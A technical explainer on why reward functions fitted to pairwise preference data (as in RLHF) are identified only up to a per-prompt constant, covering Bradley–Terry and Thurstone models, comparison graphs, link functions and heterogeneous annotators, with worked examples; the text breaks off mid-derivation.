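# Identifying reward functions from preference data: shift invariance and normalisation

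## What is learned when a reward is fitted to preferences?

A reward function assigns a number to each option a decision-maker has in a given situation, with higher numbers for the options people prefer. Researchers can't observe these numbers directly, so they ask people to choose between two options at a time, then find the numbers under which the recorded choices are most probable. Psychologists were using this method in the 1920s, and food scientists and market researchers adopted it later. Economists model consumer choice with closely related equations. AI developers now use the method to train language models, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

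Comparisons between options in the same situation can determine the differences between their rewards, but not the overall level of those rewards.

### Comparisons as data

The situation is the state, s, and the option is the action, a, so the reward is a function r(s,a). For a language model, the state is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and the action is the complete response.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbot answers. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer. Reward fitting uses only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, with no information about how much better the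 preferred answer was or whether either was any good.

Raters are asked to compare responses instead of scoring them because comparing can be easier. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. In *Paired Comparisons*, the statistician Ralph Bradley (1982) recalls coming to comparisons through an interest in tasting experiments, where there is no natural measuring scale and judges' senses tire if they face many samples at once.

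The labels are opinions given under particular conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and warns that a labeler may reward length, or a confident tone in a wrong answer. Because even two careful annotators can disagree, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat each label as a draw from a population. Each pair of responses then has a probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the first to the second. A reward model has to reproduce those probabilities.

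### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952 Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simple rule for them. Each item i has a positive strength wᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. (The rule was older than its authors knew. Bradley credits Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1929.)

Now write each strength as the exponential of a reward, wᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ). The result is

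P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two rewards are equal. Work on language models nearly always uses this second form and adds the state: people prefer a to b in state s with probability σ(r(s,a) − r(s,b)). Doubling every strength in the first form amounts to adding log 2 to every reward in the second. Neither operation changes a single probability.

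The formula also has a reading in terms of what happens when somebody chooses. Suppose that an option's value to the judge, at the moment of judging, is its reward plus some random noise ε, and that the judge picks the option with the larger total. Then a wins when

r(s,a) + ε(a) > r(s,b) + ε(b),

which rearranges to ε(b) − ε(a) < r(s,a) − r(s,b). If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, the probability of this event depends only on the reward gap. Economists call this a random utility model. The increasing function that turns the gap into a probability is the link function, and the noise determines its shape. If the ε's are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution and the link is exactly σ. The noise also sets the unit of reward, since a gap counts as large or small only against the size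 of the random part.

This picture goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone was studying how people judge things like handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he began with the observation that the same specimen can seem better to the same person on one occasion than on another. He assumed that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution, which gives a slightly different S-shaped link. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in applications, and cites a comparison on test data about typewriter carbon paper.

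With a single observer, the noise ε represents inconsistency in that person's judgments. Preference data for language models pool many annotators, so ε also includes lasting disagreement between people. Halpern and colleagues object that the usual practice treats this disagreement as error around a shared truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that when preferences differ between groups, the fitted reward can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody openly chose for weighing one group's preferences against another's. The simplest setting assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that one true reward function underlies all the labels, but even then the preferences don't fully determine the reward.

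### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Given N comparisons, in which response aₙ beat response bₙ on prompt sₙ, the usual estimate is the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood

Σₙ log σ(r(sₙ,aₙ) − r(sₙ,bₙ)).

Each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the label the annotator chose. If there are only two responses and the first wins k of n comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is log(k/(n − k)). For example, 731 wins in 1,000 give a gap of almost exactly 1.

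With more items, the comparisons have to share parameters. Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons. The estimated strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The second variant's chance of beating the first is 0.828 under the model, while the tasters preferred it in 112 of 140 trials, or 0.80. No taster compared the third variant with the fourth, but the model still gives a probability of 0.616 in favour of the third, because both had been compared with the first and the second. A goodness-of-fit test gave Bradley no reason to doubt the model.

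A language model can produce far too many responses to give each its own parameter. Developers instead take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that returns a single number, as Liu and colleagues describe. They then train the whole network on batches of comparisons to raise the same log-likelihood. If they trained only the new layer, and it were linear, this would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The trained network can score responses that no annotator has seen. But as in the taste test, the training data contain only comparisons, with no target values for the absolute reward.

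### Two prompts, one set of probabilities

To see what is lost, suppose prompts A and B each have three responses, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A and −3, −4 and −5 for B, all on a common scale. The model then handles A well and B badly, and its best response to B has a reward three points lower than its worst response to A.

The Bradley–Terry probabilities need only the gaps. A gap of 1 gives σ(1) = 0.731, and a gap of 2 gives σ(2) = 0.881.

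| Prompt | True rewards | Best over middle | Middle over worst | Best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| B | −3, −4, −5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

The strengths give the same result. The best two responses have strengths 7.389 and 2.718 for A, and 0.0498 and 0.0183 for B. Both pairs have a ratio of e to 1, so both give a probability of 0.731.

Suppose annotators judge each pair 1,000 times. For either prompt, they will prefer the best response to the middle one about 731 times and to the worst one about 881 times. Someone given only the two sets of tallies could not tell which set belonged to the good answers.

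### Identification, estimation error and the choice of a zero

In statistics, a quantity is identified when the exact distribution of the data, which an infinite sample would give, determines it uniquely. In the example, the gap between the best and middle responses is identified because only a gap of 1 yields a probability of 0.731. The level of the rewards is not identified, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps unchanged. The rewards (2, 1, 0), (−3, −4, −5) and (102, 101, 100) therefore all give the same three probabilities.

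Estimation error is a different problem, and more data reduces it. The standard error of the estimated gap between the best and middle responses falls from about 0.07 with 1,000 comparisons of the two to about 0.007 with 100,000. The extra comparisons still do not determine whether the middle response to prompt B should have a reward of −4 or +1.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a series of results, from 2004 onward, showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. Here "true parameters" must mean the parameters after someone has fixed the free constant. The theorems show that the estimated differences between rewards converge to the true differences as the data grow, but the rewards' absolute level depends on the constant chosen.

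All reward functions that produce the same preference probabilities form an equivalence class. A normalisation is a rule that picks one member of each class, which fixes the numbers to report or store. Among the founders of the subject, Bradley and Terry required the strengths to sum to one, and Thurstone proposed giving one specimen the value zero, "since the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary". Another common rule, zero-sum normalisation, makes the rewards in each state sum to zero.

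Thurstone could have placed the zero at a different specimen of handwriting and every distance on the scale would have been the same, so his choice did not show that the specimen had no merit. The same is true of the two prompts. Under the zero-sum rule, both get the rewards (1, 0, −1). If the worst response is fixed at zero, both get (2, 1, 0), which matches the truth for A but is off by five points for B. The data give no reason to prefer either version. A zero in a fitted reward therefore reflects the analyst's convention, and it is a mistake to read it as "neither good nor bad". Zhao concludes that developers of language models should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and should not interpret the raw score as an absolute utility.

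### What the reward is for

In the taste test the estimates were the end product. In RLHF they are an intermediate one, because developers go on to train a language model to produce responses that score well. The language model is a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The standard objective is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(s,a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))].

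The first expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The second runs over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The positive number β is the price of moving. (Notation varies: Liu and colleagues write τ for this price, while Halpern and colleagues write β⁻¹, so that a large β in their survey means a weak penalty.)

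Developers include the penalty because the fitted reward only approximates the annotators' preferences. It is most reliable for responses like those the annotators compared, and a policy that maximised it without the penalty could drift toward odd responses that the reward model overrates.

Prompt A shows how the two terms trade off. If the reference policy gives each of the three responses probability one third, its expected reward is 1 and its divergence is zero. A policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from best to worst, has an expected reward of 1.5 and a divergence of about 0.20. Moving from the reference policy to this one raises the objective from 1 to about 1.30 at β = 1, but lowers it to about 0.90 at β = 3.

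## Why is reward identified only up to a constant for each state?

Prompts A and B had rewards five points apart and identical preference probabilities. In general, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and no other change to the rewards does. Each proof takes a few lines.

### Adding a constant changes no probability

Take any reward function r and any function c of the state alone, and let r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s). For two actions in the same state,

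r′(s,a) − r′(s,b) = r(s,a) + c(s) − r(s,b) − c(s) = r(s,a) − r(s,b).

The preference probability depends only on this difference, so it stays the same, as does every term of the log-likelihood for any dataset of any size. Zhao proves this for the Bradley–Terry model, but the proof doesn't depend on the logistic function, so it also works with Thurstone's normal curve.

The function c can be any function of the prompt, such as the number of words in it or a separate random number for each prompt. It can't depend on the response. A bonus of 0.1 for every word of the response, for example, would change the reward gap between a long response and a short one, and so change the preference probabilities.

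### Equal probabilities force equal differences

Now suppose that r and r′ give the same probability for every pair of actions in state s. With F for the link function,

F(r(s,a) − r(s,b)) = F(r′(s,a) − r′(s,b)).

If F is strictly increasing, two different gaps can't have the same probability, so the gaps are equal. Moving terms across gives

r′(s,a) − r(s,a) = r′(s,b) − r(s,b).

The action b doesn't appear on the left and a doesn't appear on the right, so both sides equal a number c(s) that is the same for every action in the state. The two reward functions therefore differ by the shift c(s), with r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s).

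For the Bradley–Terry model, inverting the link means taking the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 0.731 gives a gap of 1. The analyst has to know the link, because with a standard normal curve the same probability would give a gap of about 0.62.

Annotators don't have to compare every pair. If they compare the best response to prompt A with the middle one, and the middle one with the worst, the two gaps of 1 add up to a gap of 2 between best and worst. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that, within one context, the log-odds determine the scores up to an additive constant if a chain of comparisons links every pair of candidates. This result concerns uniqueness; scores that reproduce the log-odds exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, as they do for prompt A, where 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

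### The equivalence class

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a way of training a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, and their theory starts from this ambiguity. They define two reward functions as equivalent if and only if

r(s,a) − r′(s,a) = f(s) for some function f.

Differing only by a function of the state is an equivalence relation on reward functions. A reward function differs from itself by f = 0. Swapping r and r′ changes f to −f. If r differs from r′ by f, and r′ from r″ by g, then r differs from r″ by f + g. The relation therefore sorts all reward functions into classes that don't overlap.

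Their Lemma 1 states that two reward functions from the same class induce the same preference distribution. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known under-specification. (Their Lemma 2 makes a similar statement about the policies that the rewards lead to.)

Lemma 1 shows that the constants cancel, but it does not rule out two reward functions from different classes producing the same preferences, which would make the ambiguity worse than one constant per state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) says that a data source determines the reward up to a set of transformations when two reward functions yield the same data if and only if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. Lemma 1 proves one direction for shifts c(s), and the inversion argument proves the converse when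 the link is known and strictly increasing and there are enough comparisons in each state. Under those conditions, preferences determine the reward up to shifts c(s), and the class contains exactly the reward functions that fit the infinite sample.

The state here is everything that the two options have in common. *A-IPO* (2025) conditions the reward on both the prompt and the user's intent, so the reward has a free constant for each combination of prompt and intent. Similarly, a reward with a separate value for each annotator would have a free constant for each combination of prompt and annotator.

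### Why there isn't just one constant

Each term of the log-likelihood contains two responses to the same prompt, so no term contains rewards for both prompt A and prompt B. All the rewards for A can therefore shift by a constant, with the rewards for B unchanged, without affecting the likelihood. This means the data cannot determine the gap between the reward for an answer to A and the reward for an answer to B. A single free constant for the whole reward function would be less of a problem, because it would shift every reward by the same amount and leave that gap correct.

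Keep A's rewards at (2, 1, 0) and take the same tallies for B as before, with 731, 731 and 881 wins in 1,000 for the better response. Here are three candidate reward functions for B:

| Rewards for B | How B's responses stand against A's | Log-likelihood of B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −4, −5 | All worse than A's worst | −1,529.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Level with A's | −1,529.5 |
| 7, 6, 5 | All better than A's best | −1,529.5 |

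The first row is correct, but the labels are equally probable under the third row, where the model does far better at B than at A. The comparisons therefore can't be used to tell which of the two rows is correct.

Rankings of whole language models have one free constant overall, rather than one for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this use of the Bradley-Terry model with reward modelling. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models, each language model is a player with one score for all prompts. The site had 130 players and more than 1.7 million comparisons, and only one constant is free because the comparisons connect all the players, directly or through others. In reward modelling, each response to each prompt is a separate player, which usually plays a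 single match, against another response to the same prompt.

### Counting the free constants

We can count the undetermined constants exactly using a comparison graph, which has a node for each response to each prompt and an edge between any two nodes that annotators have compared. The graph is made up of connected components, and within each component a path of comparisons links any two nodes.

Within a connected piece of the graph, the reward difference between two nodes is the sum of the differences along a path between them, so fixing the reward of one node fixes the rest. No path joins separate pieces, so the rewards in each piece can shift by their own constant. The number of free constants is therefore the number of connected pieces, and a graph with n nodes and k pieces has n − k independent identified differences. The two prompts together have six nodes and two pieces, which leaves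 two free constants and four identified differences.

One constant per state is thus the best case. If annotators compare four responses to a prompt as two separate pairs, that prompt has two unconnected pieces and two constants, and the data don't show which pair was better. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses. If each response appears once, 100,000 responses form 50,000 pieces, so there are as many free constants as reward gaps to estimate. A neural network will still score all 100,000 responses, but no comparison links two pieces, so their relative level depends on the network's architecture and training.

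### A flat direction in the likelihood

The same count appears in the curvature of the log-likelihood, which governs how precisely the data pin down each combination of rewards. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, write out the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With its sign reversed, it is

L = Σ wᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, where wᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ).

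The sum runs over pairs of nodes. Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times annotators compared i with j, pᵢⱼ is the model's probability that i wins, and eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Mathematicians call a matrix of this form a weighted graph Laplacian. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of an edge, and each diagonal entry is the total weight of the edges at that node. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, prompt A gives

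| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 301.6 | −196.6 | −105.0 |
| Middle | −196.6 | 393.2 | −196.6 |
| Worst | −105.0 | −196.6 | 301.6 |

Every row sums to zero, so multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives zero. To see that no other direction is flat, move the rewards in a direction z. The curvature is then

zᵀLz = Σ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²,

an identity that Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, use for networks of this kind. The weights are positive wherever there is an edge, because the logistic function never reaches 0 or 1. The sum can vanish only if z takes equal values at the two ends of every edge, which makes it constant on each connected piece. Raising the best response and lowering the worst, z = (1, 0, −1), gives a curvature of about 813. Raising all three together gives exactly zero.

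The matrix for both prompts has six rows, with two copies of the block above and zeros elsewhere. Its flat directions are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and their combinations, so each piece has one independent flat direction. This matrix is also the Fisher information, up to a scale factor, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains. Fisher information measures how much information a sample provides about a parameter, and it is zero for the level of each piece, whatever the sample size.

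Han and colleagues compare the graph to an electrical network. Rewards are voltages, and each compared pair is a wire with conductance wᵢⱼ. Current depends only on voltage differences, so raising every voltage by the same amount changes no current. In large samples, the squared standard error of an estimated gap is the effective resistance between the two nodes. Between the best and middle responses to A, the direct wire alone gives a standard error of 0.071. Adding the path through the worst response lowers it to 0.061. No wire connects a response to A with a response to B, so the resistance between them is infinite.

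### Rankings of several responses

Annotators sometimes put several responses in order instead of judging pairs. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case. It describes an annotator who picks a favourite from all K responses, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). The probability of the order a₁, a₂, …, a_K is

∏ₖ exp(r(s,aₖ)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(s,aⱼ)),

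where the product runs over k from 1 to K. With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Rafailov and colleagues prove Lemma 1 at this level of generality. Adding f(s) to every reward multiplies the numerator of each fraction and every term in its denominator by exp(f(s)), which cancels. Conversely, the probability that a comes first divided by the probability that b comes first is exp(r(s,a) − r(s,b)), so the first-place probabilities alone determine every difference in reward within a state.

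Under this model, the order best, middle, worst has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 for prompt A. Prompt B gives the same probability, since its first factor is 0.0498/0.0748 = 0.665 and its second is also unchanged. Rankings can reduce the number of undetermined constants within a prompt, because ranking four responses connects them all, while comparing them in two separate pairs leaves two unconnected groups. Rankings still can't connect responses to different prompts.

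### Losses that do fix a level

The invariance comes from a loss built on differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that preference datasets may also hold scalar ratings, and developers can fit those by ordinary regression, minimising

Σ (r(s,a) − y(s,a))²,

where y(s,a) is the rating. Adding a constant to r now changes the loss. Suppose that raters give the responses to prompt B the scores −3, −4 and −5. The three candidate reward functions for B, which tied on log-likelihood, have squared errors of 0, 75 and 300. Exactly one constant minimises the loss for each prompt, namely the average amount by which the ratings exceed the unshifted rewards. The level then rests on how raters use their scale.

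A loss can also fix a level when the data contain no information about it. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, given only that response, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. A shift would change this loss too. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, the best response wins 80.6% of its comparisons, the middle one 50% and the worst 19.4%, for both prompt A and prompt B. An accurate classifier would therefore score the responses at about 1.42, 0 and −1.42 on both prompts, and its scores would also omit the five-point difference between the prompts.

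## When are the reward differences themselves identified?

If annotators prefer the best response to prompt A over the worst 88.1% of the time, the gap between the two rewards is 2 under the Bradley–Terry model. That value depends not only on the data but also on assumptions about how annotators choose, how noisy their choices are, which pairs they saw and whether they all have the same preferences. If one of these assumptions fails, the data may leave more than one constant per prompt undetermined, which normalisation can't fix.

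### The link function

Under the normal link, with the standard deviation of the noise difference set to 1, a win rate of 0.881 means a gap of 1.18 instead of 2. Most of the disagreement is a matter of units, since the noise difference in the logistic model has a standard deviation of about 1.81. Dividing the logistic gaps by 1.65 brings the two scales close together, which explains the similar results that Bradley reports:

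| Win rate | Logistic gap | Logistic gap ÷ 1.65 | Normal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.881 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 1.18 |

With only two responses, either link can match any win rate. A third response provides a check, because the gap between the best and worst responses must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. For prompt A, it does under the logistic link, where 1 + 1 = 2. Under the normal link, the two smaller gaps add up to 0.616 + 0.616 = 1.232, which implies that the best response beats the worst 89.1% of the time, not 88.1%. So no choice of rewards lets the normal link reproduce all three probabilities. But with 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the discrepancy is smaller than its standard error, and it reaches two standard errors only at about 9,000.

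Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, develop a general test of this kind. They find the best-fitting rewards under a candidate link and measure how far the resulting probabilities are from the observed ones. When annotators compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest discrepancy that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). A rejection doesn't prove that another link would fit better, because cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fail the test under every link. With three responses, if annotators never compare the best with the worst, the test can't rule out any link, because two reward gaps can always be chosen to match two win rates.

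What if the analyst assumes nothing about the link except that it is increasing? Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that additivity still settles a good deal. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well under different links, so that a gap of t in one corresponds to a gap of m(t) in the other, for some increasing function m. Gaps add up in both, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v),

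and the only increasing functions with this property are multiples, m(u) = ku. What remains free is one scale for the whole reward function and one constant per prompt. The argument needs one link for all prompts, at least three responses to a prompt, and data rich enough to contain triples with nearly every combination of gaps. Prompt A alone shows only that the gap behind 0.881 is twice the gap behind 0.731.

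Assuming the wrong link can hurt performance. In two simulated control tasks in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a mismatched link typically lowered an existing method's average return by at least 200 points, compared with about 50 for a method designed to work without knowing the link.

### The size of the noise

Thurstone's model in its general form, as *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives it, lets every item have its own average score μ and its own standard deviation σ:

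P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative distribution function. Multiplying every μ and every σ by ten changes nothing. The unit of reward is therefore as much a convention as its zero, and the standard logistic link fixes it by fixing the amount of noise.

A single unknown scale has a limited effect, because doubling all the rewards in the training objective changes the best policy in the same way as halving β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Kallus avoids the issue by limiting the divergence instead of penalising it, so that the scale no longer affects the best policy.

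If the noise varies from prompt to prompt, the data don't identify even the relative sizes of reward gaps on different prompts. Suppose prompt B is a medical question, and annotators' judgments of its responses are twice as noisy as those for prompt A. Then a win rate of 0.731 corresponds to a gap of 2 on B but only 1 on A. In general, r(s,a) and k(s)r(s,a) + c(s) fit equally well for any positive k(s), because a small difference in quality and a large one that is hard to see can produce the same win rate. If every response has its own noise level, even a single prompt can have more unknowns than win rates. Three responses have four unknowns (three averages and three standard deviations, less an origin and a unit) but only three win rates.

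Reward differences can't be identified from choices without noise. If annotators always chose the response with the higher reward, the rewards (2, 1, 0), (100, 1, 0) and (2, 1.99, 0) would all predict the same choices. The data would be ordinal, giving only the order of the rewards. Fitting a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of the gaps are meaningful, relies on people choosing the lower-reward response more often when the gap is small.

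The sizes matter as soon as outcomes are uncertain. Compare getting the middle response for certain with a coin toss between the best and the worst. The two options are equally good under (2, 1, 0), the coin toss is far better under (100, 1, 0), and the certain option is better under (2, 1.99, 0). Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make this argument for collecting evidence about the strength of preferences. A reward model trained on one label per pair, they point out, has to infer strength by generalising between comparisons. They add response times, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and compare these times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations this matched the performance of ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting with 61 to 83% of the data. (Labels that tie responses to fixed reference points can also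 supply a scale.)

### Wins in both directions

A connected comparison graph leaves one free constant per prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the likelihood has a maximum. Suppose one of two responses wins all ten of their comparisons. The log-likelihood is −3.13 at a reward gap of 1, −0.07 at a gap of 5 and −0.0005 at a gap of 10. It keeps rising towards zero as the gap grows, so no finite estimate maximises it.

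L. R. Ford found the exact condition in 1957. For every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other. Wu and colleagues restate this by drawing arrows from winners to losers and requiring that one can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. They also prove that the condition stays the same under any linear normalisation that fixes the constant, so choosing a different zero can't make an estimate exist when the condition fails.

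Strictly, this is a failure of the sample and not of identification. Finite rewards give every response some chance of winning, so with enough comparisons of each pair the upsets will come. With ten comparisons of each pair for prompt A, Ford's condition fails about 2.4% of the time, nearly always because the best response never loses or the worst never wins. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance of failure for any connected graph by

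n(n − 1) · (κ/(1 + κ))^L,

where κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest and L is the smallest number of comparisons for any compared pair. For prompt A, 50 comparisons per pair bring the bound down to about 1%.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) works out the fitted win probabilities when the condition fails. If the arrows lead from i to j and back, the fitted probability that i wins is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from i to j, it is exactly 1. If they lead in neither direction, every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well. Standard fitting routines show few signs that the condition has failed other than converging slowly or hitting their iteration limit.

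Language-model datasets typically contain one labelled pair per prompt, so Ford's condition fails on every prompt because the winner is undefeated. If each response had its own parameter, the estimated reward gap would be infinite for every pair.

Sharing parameters across prompts makes the estimated reward differences finite. Suppose a crude model sets reward to w times the length of the response in hundreds of words, and on each of 1,000 prompts one response is 100 words longer than the other. If the longer response wins 731 times, the estimate is w = 1. This estimate is finite because the pooled data contain wins in both directions, although no single prompt does. But the model assigns all 1,000 pairs a reward difference of 1, which is correct only if length is all that matters.

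The problem returns when a network is flexible enough to fit every label, because widening the gaps between scores always raises the likelihood. Their size then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. With a single win, for example, maximising log σ(g) − 0.05g² gives a gap g of 1.6, while a penalty a tenth as large gives 3.4. Capping the scores also guarantees a finite estimate, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* objects that the analyst rarely knows the right cap.

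Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, replace graph connectivity with a measure that works with shared parameters. For each pair of reward functions that the network could represent, they divide how much the two functions disagree about the gaps between responses that annotators compared by how much they disagree about responses to the same prompt in general. The connectivity is the smallest such ratio. It is zero if two functions agree on every compared pair but differ, by more than a constant per prompt, on other responses. In the paper's synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

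### When no reward function fits

Real preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model at all. Suppose that people prefer x to y and y to z with probability 0.731 each, but are evenly split between x and z. The first two results imply a gap of 2 between x and z, and the third implies a gap of 0. Maximum likelihood still returns an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, it minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. The fitted gap therefore depends on the mix of comparisons:

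| Comparisons of x with z, for each comparison of x with y or of y with z | Fitted gap between x and z | Fitted probability that x beats z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

People's preferences are the same in all three rows, but the fitted reward gaps differ and would still differ with more data. A developer who changes which responses annotators see will change the fitted reward gaps, even between responses that appear in both datasets.

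The Bradley–Terry model can also fit perfectly when the comparisons have little to do with anyone's taste. Developers sometimes build comparisons artificially, taking the "preferred" response from a strong model and the "rejected" one from a weak model. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two responses are drawn independently given the prompt, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and the reward it recovers is log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models produce the response. A response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, whether or not people like it.

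### When annotators want different things

Preference datasets usually don't record which annotator gave which label. Suppose each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own reward function. The pooled win rate is then an average of logistic functions, which in general can't be written as a logistic function of the differences in a single reward function. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry models have no Bradley–Terry representation.

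Shirali and colleagues then ask what a single reward for everyone should be. Each annotator type's reward has its own free constant, and a sensible way of combining rewards shouldn't let these constants affect how responses compare. An average passes this test, because adding cᵤ to the rewards of each type u adds the same amount to the average for every response. Judging each response by its least satisfied annotator fails it. If one annotator gives a and b rewards of 1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, adding 10 to the second annotator's rewards makes a the winner, while adding 10 to the first's makes b the winner. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) pass the test.

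Choice data alone don't determine how to scale one annotator's rewards relative to another's, which economists know as the problem of comparing utility between people. If one annotator prefers a by 1 and another prefers b by 1, the average is a tie. Multiplying the first annotator's rewards and noise by 3 changes neither person's choices, but the average then favours a by 1. Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator avoids this only by giving everyone the same amount of noise, so people who answer more consistently get larger reward gaps and therefore more influence on the average.

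Even if the scales were settled, anonymous labels would not determine the average reward. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people prefer response 2 by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer response 1 by 10.5. Response 2 wins about 56% of comparisons, so a fitted reward puts it ahead by 0.24, even though response 1 is ahead by 0.6 on average reward.

Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. The proof takes any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds enough indifferent people to bring the average back to where it was. If everyone prefers a by 1, a wins 73.1% of comparisons. If 1% of people prefer a by 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but a wins only 50.5%. As γ grows, every comparison approaches a 50% chance either way, whatever the average was, so no algorithm is guaranteed to recover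 even the order of the average rewards from a bounded number of labels.

What the fitted reward does follow, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, is the Borda count. This ranks each response by its chance of beating an alternative drawn at random from the dataset, so the ranking can depend on which alternatives the dataset contains. Take two equally common types with these rewards:

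| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the dataset, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% moves response 1 above response 2 in the fitted ranking. When all three responses are equally common, doubling the noise also reverses the order of responses 1 and 2. With a single type of annotator, doubling the noise would only shrink the gaps between the fitted rewards.

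Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for groups of respondents on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to see how common such reversals might be. Changing how often each option appears as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of the questions and the top choice on 136.

Knowing more about the annotators gets around the impossibility. Suppose one member of each type labels every pair, and keep only the pairs on which they all agree. The odds that the agreed winner is a are then

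∏ᵤ σ(gᵤ) / ∏ᵤ σ(−gᵤ) = exp(Σᵤ gᵤ),

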